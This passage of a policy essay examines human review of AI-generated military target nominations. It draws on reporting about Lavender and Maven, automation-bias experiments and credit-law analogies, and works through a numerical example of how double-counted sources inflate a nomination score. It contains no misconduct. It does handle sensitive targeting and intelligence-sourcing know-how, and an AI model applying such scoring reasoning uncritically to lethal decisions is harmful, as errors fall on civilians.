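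Another provision in the Senate committee's draft may matter more to reviewers. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a proposal from Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. In the sample folder, an agency found the recreation area through its own expertise. If analysts leave the reading of imagery to software, they may lose the ability to make that kind of correction, however good the summary is.

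International proposals focus on weapons that can attack without further human approval. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. The Cove also mentions a joint statement that 42 states made in September 2025 to a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons. When software sends a nomination to a human reviewer, the problem is different because it concerns whether the reviewer knows enough to refuse.

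At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI might propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Requiring more evidence with each nomination would give reviewers more to read and could worsen this problem unless commanders also limited how many nominations each reviewer handled.

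### What officers said about Lavender

The best-known account of how reviewers check target nominations is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine on 3 April 2024. It concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza. As Utrecht University notes, the account is based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers, and the article does not name them.

According to Fortune (2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many of these characteristics they had. A high score made someone a potential target. The list of potential targets reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people at one point.

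According to a passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. Another, identified as B. in an excerpt quoted by Common Dreams, also described a check lasting a few seconds.

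The officers said the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have let through every man the system had wrongly marked as a militant.

The Israeli military disputes this account, including the claim that it required no thorough check. It told reporters that the software's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions. Officers could have ignored such a rule even if it existed on paper, but outsiders can't tell without the orders and the review records.

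Fortune could not verify the officers' account. Six officers can't establish how long a typical review took across an army, and those who talk to a critical magazine may be unusually troubled by what they did. They agree on some damaging details and were describing their own work, but their testimony can't show how many mistakes a longer review would have caught.

If the officers are right, a per-source summary alone would have changed little, because they had no duty to look at the intelligence and someone who spends 20 seconds on a case can't use a list of ten sources. A rule requiring summaries would also have had to require officers to read them and give them time to do so.

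Finding time to read a short summary for each target would not have been hard. Reviewing 37,000 targets takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 1,233 hours at two minutes each, which is enough time to read a short summary. Split among 20 officers, the longer reviews come to roughly 62 hours per officer, which an army could manage in under two weeks. Actual vetting takes far longer. At the American pace of about 20 targets per round, the same list would need 1,850 rounds.

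A summary could also have been faithful and still misleading. Fortune reports that Lavender's data on militants included some civil defence rescue workers, so the system may have learned to treat a rescuer's habits as signs of militancy. Suppose it marked a rescue worker mainly because of his phone contacts. A summary would correctly list those contacts as the largest factor, and a reviewer would have no reason to object, even though reading the calls themselves might reveal that he was arranging ambulances.

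### What reporting on Maven can show

The closest American system is Maven, which began as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, now shows commanders information on a digital map. By March 2026 every US regional command used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and the Pentagon planned to give it permanent funding.

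The fullest recent investigation looks back at Maven's early years. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, worked with Airwars, an organisation that records civilian casualties, and compared US strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

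| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mainly because the US carried out more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a rise in the rate to 0.52 per strike.

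Maven may not have caused either increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and the investigation concludes that isolating the effect of AI in enough cases is "nigh impossible". Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, therefore claims only that the data contain no evidence that early military AI reduced harm. This finding can be used to challenge claims that it did, but it doesn't show what reviewers saw before each strike.

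The investigation also covers one attack in which Maven's role is clearer. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm worker and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack. The friends were killed, and the farm worker lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*.

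Maven detected a real vehicle, but if the investigation is correct, the mistake was about who was in it. A summary stating that the detection came from video alone might have prompted the commander to ask what else linked the vehicle to the enemy. Or the commander might have known that it was only video and attacked because the raid seemed to leave no time. Without the second review, nobody outside the military can tell which is closer to the truth.

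Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the 2026 campaign against Iran, said that humans would always decide what to shoot, and that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), an opinion piece, also calls it a misunderstanding that AI has removed humans from these decisions. Neither source describes what reviewers read or how often they reject a nomination. Those details matter because a human can make every final decision and still have little basis for disagreeing with the software.

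Slower checking also has drawbacks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired general David Deptula recalls that early in the Afghan war a four-star general had to approve every bomb. He says these restrictions let the Taliban leader Mullah Omar escape, and argues that the problem in Afghanistan was policy, not a shortage of intelligence.

The magazine also suggests that AI could make vetting faster and more accurate. That may be true of the slow parts of the work, such as finding every earlier report on a building, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the reviewer then makes a better decision.

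### An experiment with the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people use AI advice in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from either a human or an AI. The participants were members of the public, so the results don't directly show how trained officers behave.

How much people relied on the AI depended on how much they knew about AI in general. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves, and whether the researchers described the human or AI adviser as highly competent.

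A short course on AI might therefore make reviewers trust it more than they should. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so people who know a little about AI may differ in other ways that explain the result. The finding about competence is more directly relevant to a summary. If describing an adviser as competent changes how people use its advice, a high score displayed prominently in a nomination might have the same effect on reviewers, whatever sources are listed below it.

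The experiment compared advisers and descriptions of them. It didn't test whether seeing the sources behind wrong advice helped people reject it. An army could test that with its own officers, using training folders with planted mistakes. Some of those mistakes should be pairs of reports with a common origin. If reviewers catch half of the mistakes in ordinary folders, the army would need about 170 independent judgements of flawed folders with the summary, and another 170 without it, to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 65%. It would need somewhat more if each officer judged several folders.

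## What a required per-source summary would have to specify

An army can't test or require per-source evidence summaries until it decides what goes into them. Credit law left many such decisions to lenders, and a rule that required only "a summary of the sources" would leave those decisions to whoever builds the targeting software.

### How far the comparison with credit holds

Nobody seems to have published a comparison between reasons for credit refusals and target nominations, so specialists in the two fields have not yet had a chance to criticise it. The closest work is *Better Practices for Explainable Decisions* (2020) by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The paper cites the ECOA's requirement for specific reasons as a precedent for explaining AI decisions in general. Some military proposals contain a similar idea. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture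 to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's armed forces, would have software estimate how likely and how serious a threat is, then show the operator the chain of evidence.

The reviewer most closely resembles a loan officer, and a military inspector most closely resembles a bank examiner. No one corresponds to the refused applicant, because someone who is about to be attacked can't report that the software has the wrong house. This is a serious loss because credit law relies on applicants to catch factual errors.

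Lenders also learn the outcomes of many of their decisions, so they can check whether borrowers with a 10% predicted chance of default defaulted about 10% of the time. Even their records have a large gap, because they don't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier lending policy approved 69% of applicants, of whom 3.3% defaulted, but the default rate for all applicants was 8.7%.

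An army's records are likely to be much worse than a lender's. An attack can destroy the evidence of what a building was, and perhaps nobody will inspect the site afterwards. In Somalia, Shabibi often couldn't tell which strikes had involved AI. An army can't check a claim that its targeting software is right 90% of the time as easily as a lender can check its default rates.

A credit notice also lists only the factors that counted against the applicant, which are the ones that support the lender's decision. This is tolerable because applicants know the strengths of their own applications. If an army copied the format, its summaries would list only the evidence for an attack, and the reviewer would have no other way to learn of the evidence against it.

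### An invented nomination

Suppose software nominates a house as a weapons store. It works in log-odds, because this lets it add up separate pieces of evidence. A score of *L* corresponds to a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}.$$

Every house in the district starts at −2, or about 12%. The software nominates a house when its score reaches 2.2, or 90%. It has four items of evidence:

- Report A comes from an informant who named the house.
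- Report B is an intercepted call, in which a man repeats what the informant told him. A and B therefore have a common origin, which is worth 3.0 if the software counts it once.
- Item C is drone imagery of men unloading crates at night, which adds 2.0.
- Item D is a council record that lists the house as a furniture workshop, which subtracts 0.5.

The total is −2 + 3.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5, or 92%, so the software nominates the house. Here are three ways to break that score down, and a fourth column for software that wrongly treats A and B as independent:

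| | Remove one item at a time | Shapley value | Group by origin | A and B wrongly counted as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 for A and B together | 3.0 |
| Report B | 0 | 1.5 | (included above) | 3.0 |
| Imagery C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Council record D | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Starting score plus contributions | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Removing A or B alone changes nothing, because the other report contains the same information. Sudjianto and Burakov proved this result for duplicated credit inputs. A reviewer who saw the first column might conclude that neither report matters and that the case depends entirely on the imagery. The Shapley value splits the 3.0 equally, so the imagery looks like the strongest evidence and the two reports look like moderate, separate confirmations of it.

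Only grouping by origin shows that the informant's claim is the most important item. Without it, the score drops to −0.5, or 38%.

In the last column, the dangerous case, the software reports 5.5, or 99.6%, and a faithful breakdown repeats the error because the software did add 3.0 twice. The nomination also appears to pass the obvious check of removing one item at a time. Removing A or B leaves 2.5, still above the cutoff, and removing C leaves 3.5, or 97%, so no single item seems essential. In fact, the nomination fails without the informant. It also fails without the imagery, because the correct score would then be 0.5, or 62%.

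A commander might hear these numbers as words. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the general rules for American intelligence analysts, would call 92% "very likely" and 38% "unlikely". The scale stops at 99%, so it would have no term for the double-counted score, which is higher.

### Where the score starts

The starting score of −2 is based on the assumption that about one house in eight is a weapons store. If the true figure were one in a hundred, the score would start at about −4.6, and the same evidence would raise it only to −0.1, or a 48% chance that the house is a weapons store. A reviewer could then find nothing wrong with any source and still approve a nomination that is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. The summary should therefore give the starting score as a plain proportion, such as "one house in eight", and state where that figure came from.

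The rule must also specify what the software compares the house with. In credit, the choice of comparison can change which reason for a denial ranks first. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference point close to the approval standard, because a notice should explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it. By the same reasoning, the software should compare a nominated house with houses that narrowly missed nomination.

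Comparing the nomination with near misses works less well here, because imagery that most of them also had would show almost no contribution, even though the nomination fails without it. It seems better to use an ordinary house as the baseline. The summary could then state how far the score is above the cutoff and which origins the nomination needs to stay above it. The nominated house is only 0.3 above, so losing either the informant or the imagery would put it below the cutoff. This keeps the link to the approval standard without requiring anyone to choose a group of near misses.

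### Reports with a common origin

Software can't work out from the numbers alone that two reports share an origin. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for systems that combine several AI outputs before letting a robot act. Two identical outputs might come from one camera image processed twice or from two separate images. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the system needs a record of where each output came from.

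A rule on common origins therefore has to bind the agencies that supply the reports as well as the software's developer. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) comes to a similar conclusion about reports of computer attacks. Passing on the same fact repeatedly creates an echo chamber, and the paper recommends tracking which reports are independent instead of trying to solve the problem with very complex mathematics.

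*A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013) describes Horizon, a 1990s prototype meant to help submarine crews identify other vessels. Horizon came close to providing a per-source evidence summary. It marked the most influential evidence in red, listed the most and least influential items, and let the user remove a doubtful item and recalculate. But it relied on the operator to notice when two intelligence reports quoted the same source. Mansell thought dependence between sources was not a serious concern for most types of evidence but could be for intelligence reports, since crews often don't know what a report is based on. He had tried the software only on a limited set of synthetic data, so his tests don't show whether real crews would have noticed a shared source.

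Once the software has identified which reports share an origin, it still needs a rule for counting them. Jin and colleagues' system links reports with overlapping origins, keeps only the smallest amount of evidence in each linked group, and adds up the groups. When the researchers duplicated each output up to eight times, none of the system's 720 responses changed.

Linking can also merge too much. Suppose a careful analyst writes a fifth report, an overview that cites both the informant and the imagery. A rule like this would put everything except the council record into one group and keep at most 2.0, leaving a score of −0.5 or lower, and the nomination would fail because of the overview.

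Counting each origin once can also be wrong, because reports may share a source without being mere copies. Perhaps the man on the phone had heard the informant's story but had also seen some of the crates. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for such cases. If the errors in *k* reports follow a normal distribution and have correlation *ρ*, the reports are worth

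$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, reports A and B would be worth 1.33 reports, or about 4.0 in log-odds. The house would then score 3.5, or 97%, and counting the origin once would understate the case.

Shao and colleagues tested the effect of telling language models to count each source once. They gave the models six reports, three from each of two sources, with each report 65% reliable, and compared the models' answers with the exact probability. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which made their answers worse. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, and its answers got better. An inspector who checked only whether the models obeyed the count-once rule would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order.

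The rule should require the summary to group reports by origin, state how much weight the software gave the second and later reports in each group, and mark any report whose origin is unknown. In the example, the line "B repeats A and adds 3.0" would make the error obvious. The rule probably shouldn't dictate one way of counting.

Some people would have a motive to get these labels wrong. Lenders worry that applicants who know the model will change what it measures without becoming safer borrowers, which Barocas and colleagues treat as a gap between a feature and the behaviour it stands for. Targets don't see nomination summaries, so the more immediate worry is that a unit that wants a nomination approved could present one origin as two. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that a system that rewards agreement without checking where it came from can reward copies. The paper also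 cites work in which differently worded passages created false corroboration and got past filters for duplicates.

An army could assign the labelling to an office with no stake in the nomination, and have inspectors trace a random sample of labels back to the original observations. That would deter careless or dishonest labelling, but it wouldn't stop an enemy from telling a false story to a suspected informant and repeating it on a phone line the enemy knows is tapped. The two false reports would reach the army by separate routes, and an honest labeller would record them as having two origins.

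### Evidence against, and evidence nobody has

The three largest contributions are A, B and C, so a summary limited to three items would omit the council record, the only evidence against the nomination. FinRegLab's remedy for credit notices, grouping related inputs first, would also help here, because combining A and B would leave only three items. But in a case with more evidence, the contrary item would be left out again, so the rule should reserve a place for it, however small its contribution.

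Item D also matters more than −0.5 suggests. If the house is a furniture workshop, that would explain the crates, and the imagery should count for much less than 2.0. If the imagery counted for 1.0, the total would be 1.5, or 82%, which is below the cutoff. A list of separate contributions can't show that one item weakens another. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related criticism of software that explains its own recommendation. It argues that these explanations compare each alternative only with the recommended option, so they tend to persuade people instead of helping them weigh the possibilities.

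A better summary would state how well each item of evidence fits a weapons store, a workshop and an ordinary home. US intelligence analysts already have to do something similar, because ODNI's *Analytic Standards* require them to consider alternative hypotheses and acknowledge significant contrary information. That requirement may not cover nominations generated by software unless a rule extends it to them.

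Adding up evidence can also conceal a conflict. If one report adds 3.0 and another subtracts 3.0, the score is the same as if the army had no reports. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security* notes that many people find this unsatisfying. They are right, because a reviewer should treat a house that two sources disagree about differently from one that no source has mentioned. Horizon displayed the evidence for and against each conclusion separately, along with the amount that supported neither, and a nomination summary could do the same.

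The evidence from lending moderately supports including contrary items. The professional evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* caught errors by noticing when the algorithm's output didn't fit its reasons, which is easier when some of the reasons point the other way. But the list that Green and Chen showed to the public also included favourable factors, and it didn't measurably improve predictions. Reviewers would need contrary evidence to do their job, but they might not use it well.

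Missing evidence is harder to list because there is no limit to what could be missing. The British experiment with borrowers shows why a rule should still require some account of it. People who saw only the factors the algorithm had used were less likely to object when it had ignored a very large income. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a list of four items cannot tell from it that nobody has watched the house by day.

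The list could include only feasible observations that might take the score below the cutoff. Suppose a daytime drone flight would show a family at eight in ten ordinary houses but only two in ten weapons stores. Seeing a family would then change the score by log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and bring it down to 1.1, or 75%. That one flight could take this nomination below the cutoff, so the summary should list it as not flown. *Analytic Standards* already tells analysts to identify indicators that would alter their judgements. However, figures such as "eight in ten" may be guesses, and a developer could choose guesses that make the missing evidence look unimportant.

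The requirement would also have to cover the summary's wording. Lenders mostly rely on stock phrases, and targeting software could just as easily print "multiple corroborating sources" on every nomination.

Unlike Regulation B, the rule should therefore require each item to state what someone observed, when, whether it counted for or against the nomination, and by how much. The appeals court in Fischl's case moved toward such a requirement when it ruled that "credit references are insufficient" was too vague. But detailed wording is not evidence that a statement is true, because a language model can now easily write a different, detailed sentence for every house. Someone must compare each sentence with the original report to check whether it is true.

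### Time to read, and reasons to disagree

A summary that lists origins, contrary items and missing evidence takes longer to read than a score, and armies buy this software for speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a US Army demonstration of the Maven Smart System in which a team of 20 did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. If a team that small also had to check every nomination, it might not read the longer summaries.

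The best answer is to limit the number of nominations as well as the length of the summary. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) supports a call to keep the speed and scale of military systems within "the cognitive capacities of users". That limit can be expressed as a number. At ten minutes per nomination, a reviewer can check 48 in an eight-hour shift. If the software produces 500 a day, the command must either assign eleven reviewers or reduce the number of nominations.

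Commanders would resist a limit most strongly when they were under attack, and sometimes they would be right, since missing a target can also get people killed. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, which could require a shorter summary with only the number of separate origins, the strongest contrary item and the margin above the cutoff. But if officers can invoke the exception easily, they will probably do so often, and the rule could then have little practical effect.

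The credit precedent doesn't support a fixed number of items for an ordinary nomination. The CFPB's guideline of about four reasons suits a letter to an applicant, but nobody has shown that it suits a professional. A sensible alternative is to list every origin without which the score would fall below the cutoff, then the strongest contrary item, then the sum of everything else on one line. The sum matters because thirty items worth 0.1 each add as much to the score as the informant did. If it is large, the reviewer knows that the listed items don't explain the nomination.

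More reading time won't help reviewers who are already inclined to agree with the software. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that existing arrangements nominally keep a human involved, but that incentives, automation bias and political pressure undermine the human's role. A tidy list of sources could weaken that role further. In several experiments outside lending, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

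An article in Small Wars Journal proposes testing whether the operator can explain the system's inputs, logic and shortcomings, such as being unable to tell a weapon from a shovel. This would catch reviewers who hadn't looked at the nomination at all, but someone could pass by reading the summary aloud. "An informant named the house, a phone call confirmed it and a drone saw crates" is a fluent explanation, but it repeats the double-counting error. In the British experiment, the people who knew the algorithm's exact rule were the least likely to object to its bad decisions.

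It seems more promising to have reviewers judge the evidence before they see the score. In Green and Chen's lending task, people who made their own estimate first did slightly better than those who saw the score first. A reviewer could read the evidence by origin, record a judgement, and only then see the 92%. But reviewers would still know that the software had scored the nomination above the cutoff, because only those nominations reach them. An army could mix in some houses that scored below the cutoff, so that reviewers could no longer assume every file had a high score. That would take up scarce reviewing time, and the army would need a reliable way to stop anyone from attacking those houses by mistake.

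### Opening the reports without exposing the sources

In the microloan experiment *1 + 1 > 2?*, explanations improved professional decisions only when evaluators also had plenty of other information. A nomination summary should therefore link to the underlying reports. A reviewer who opens the transcript of the call might find that the man says who told him about the weapons, which a breakdown of each source's contribution would not show.

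Intelligence agencies will object that sharing the reports could expose an informant or show an enemy which phones are tapped. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than a lender's wish to protect its model, because a leak could get someone killed. But the agencies already have ways to share part of a report. *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), calls for "tearlines", sanitised versions at the lowest level of classification that still protects sources and methods. ODNI's sourcing rule also lets analysts leave details out of a citation if the reader could still find the report on a system with the right authorisation. The reviewer could read the sanitised version, and a colleague with a higher clearance could check the original.

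Sanitising a report may remove the detail that links it to another one. If two agencies run the same informant under different code names, each will delete its code name before sharing, and the reviewer will see what look like two unrelated sources. A central office could replace both code names with the same random number. The reviewer would then know that the reports share a source without knowing who it is.

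Even a number can reveal something about a source. If an informant's report and an intercepted call have the same number, a reader can infer that the informant talks to somebody whose phone is tapped. For a few sources, agencies may reasonably refuse to take that risk. The summary could then list the origin as withheld, and the army could require an officer who knows the origin to confirm that no other report in the nomination depends on it. The reviewer would have to take that officer's word, which is much weaker than being able to check.

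### What an inspector would need

Inspectors can't recalculate a contribution breakdown from the summary alone. Like an examiner who checks a lender's reason codes, they would need the version of the software that made the nomination, the starting score and how that software grouped the reports. They would also need the summary as the reviewer saw it, the time the reviewer spent on it and a log of which reports the reviewer opened. Without that log, an army could present complete summaries as evidence of review even if nobody had read them.

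The army should also keep rejected nominations, because recording reasons for only one kind of decision can hide unequal treatment, as it does in mortgage data. If it kept only the nominations that led to attacks, inspectors couldn't tell whether reviewers had rejected nominations of similar houses in another district.

The army should keep the records at least as long as anyone can bring a claim or prosecution over an attack, because investigations may start late, once survivors can travel or the war ends. Credit law is a poor guide here, since lenders can generally destroy a file years before the applicant's right to sue expires. The sourcing rule already requires agencies to retain each analytic report with its full sourcing as a document of record. A stolen archive would be a guide to every source the army had used. That risk is a bigger concern than the cost of storage, and a good reason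 to guard the archive closely and perhaps to store the sources' identities separately.

An outside audit could also make up for some of the missing outcome data. Suppose inspectors investigate 100 attacked buildings, chosen at random from those with a score of 99.6%. They should expect to find fewer than one mistake if the scores were accurate, but about eight if the software had double-counted as in the example. They could therefore discover that the scores were far too high without tracing the sources. Inspectors have to choose the buildings at random, because an army that investigates only the attacks that draw complaints will miss those that left nobody to complain.

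A good result would be less informative than a bad one, because software can look accurate on average and still count its evidence wrongly. Jin and colleagues found that, in four of twelve tests on handwriting data, counting copies as separate evidence improved two standard measures of accuracy but worsened a measure of how well the system ranked its decisions by risk. Inspectors would therefore also have to trace some of the evidence to its origins.

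US intelligence agencies have the beginnings of such a system. *Analytic Standards* set up a periodic review of their analytic reports, with findings that go to Congress. Extending the review to target nominations would give inspectors an established method and send their findings outside the armed forces. Inspectors would also need the power to demand the software itself because, as with lenders' scoring models, some faults don't show in the stated reasons.
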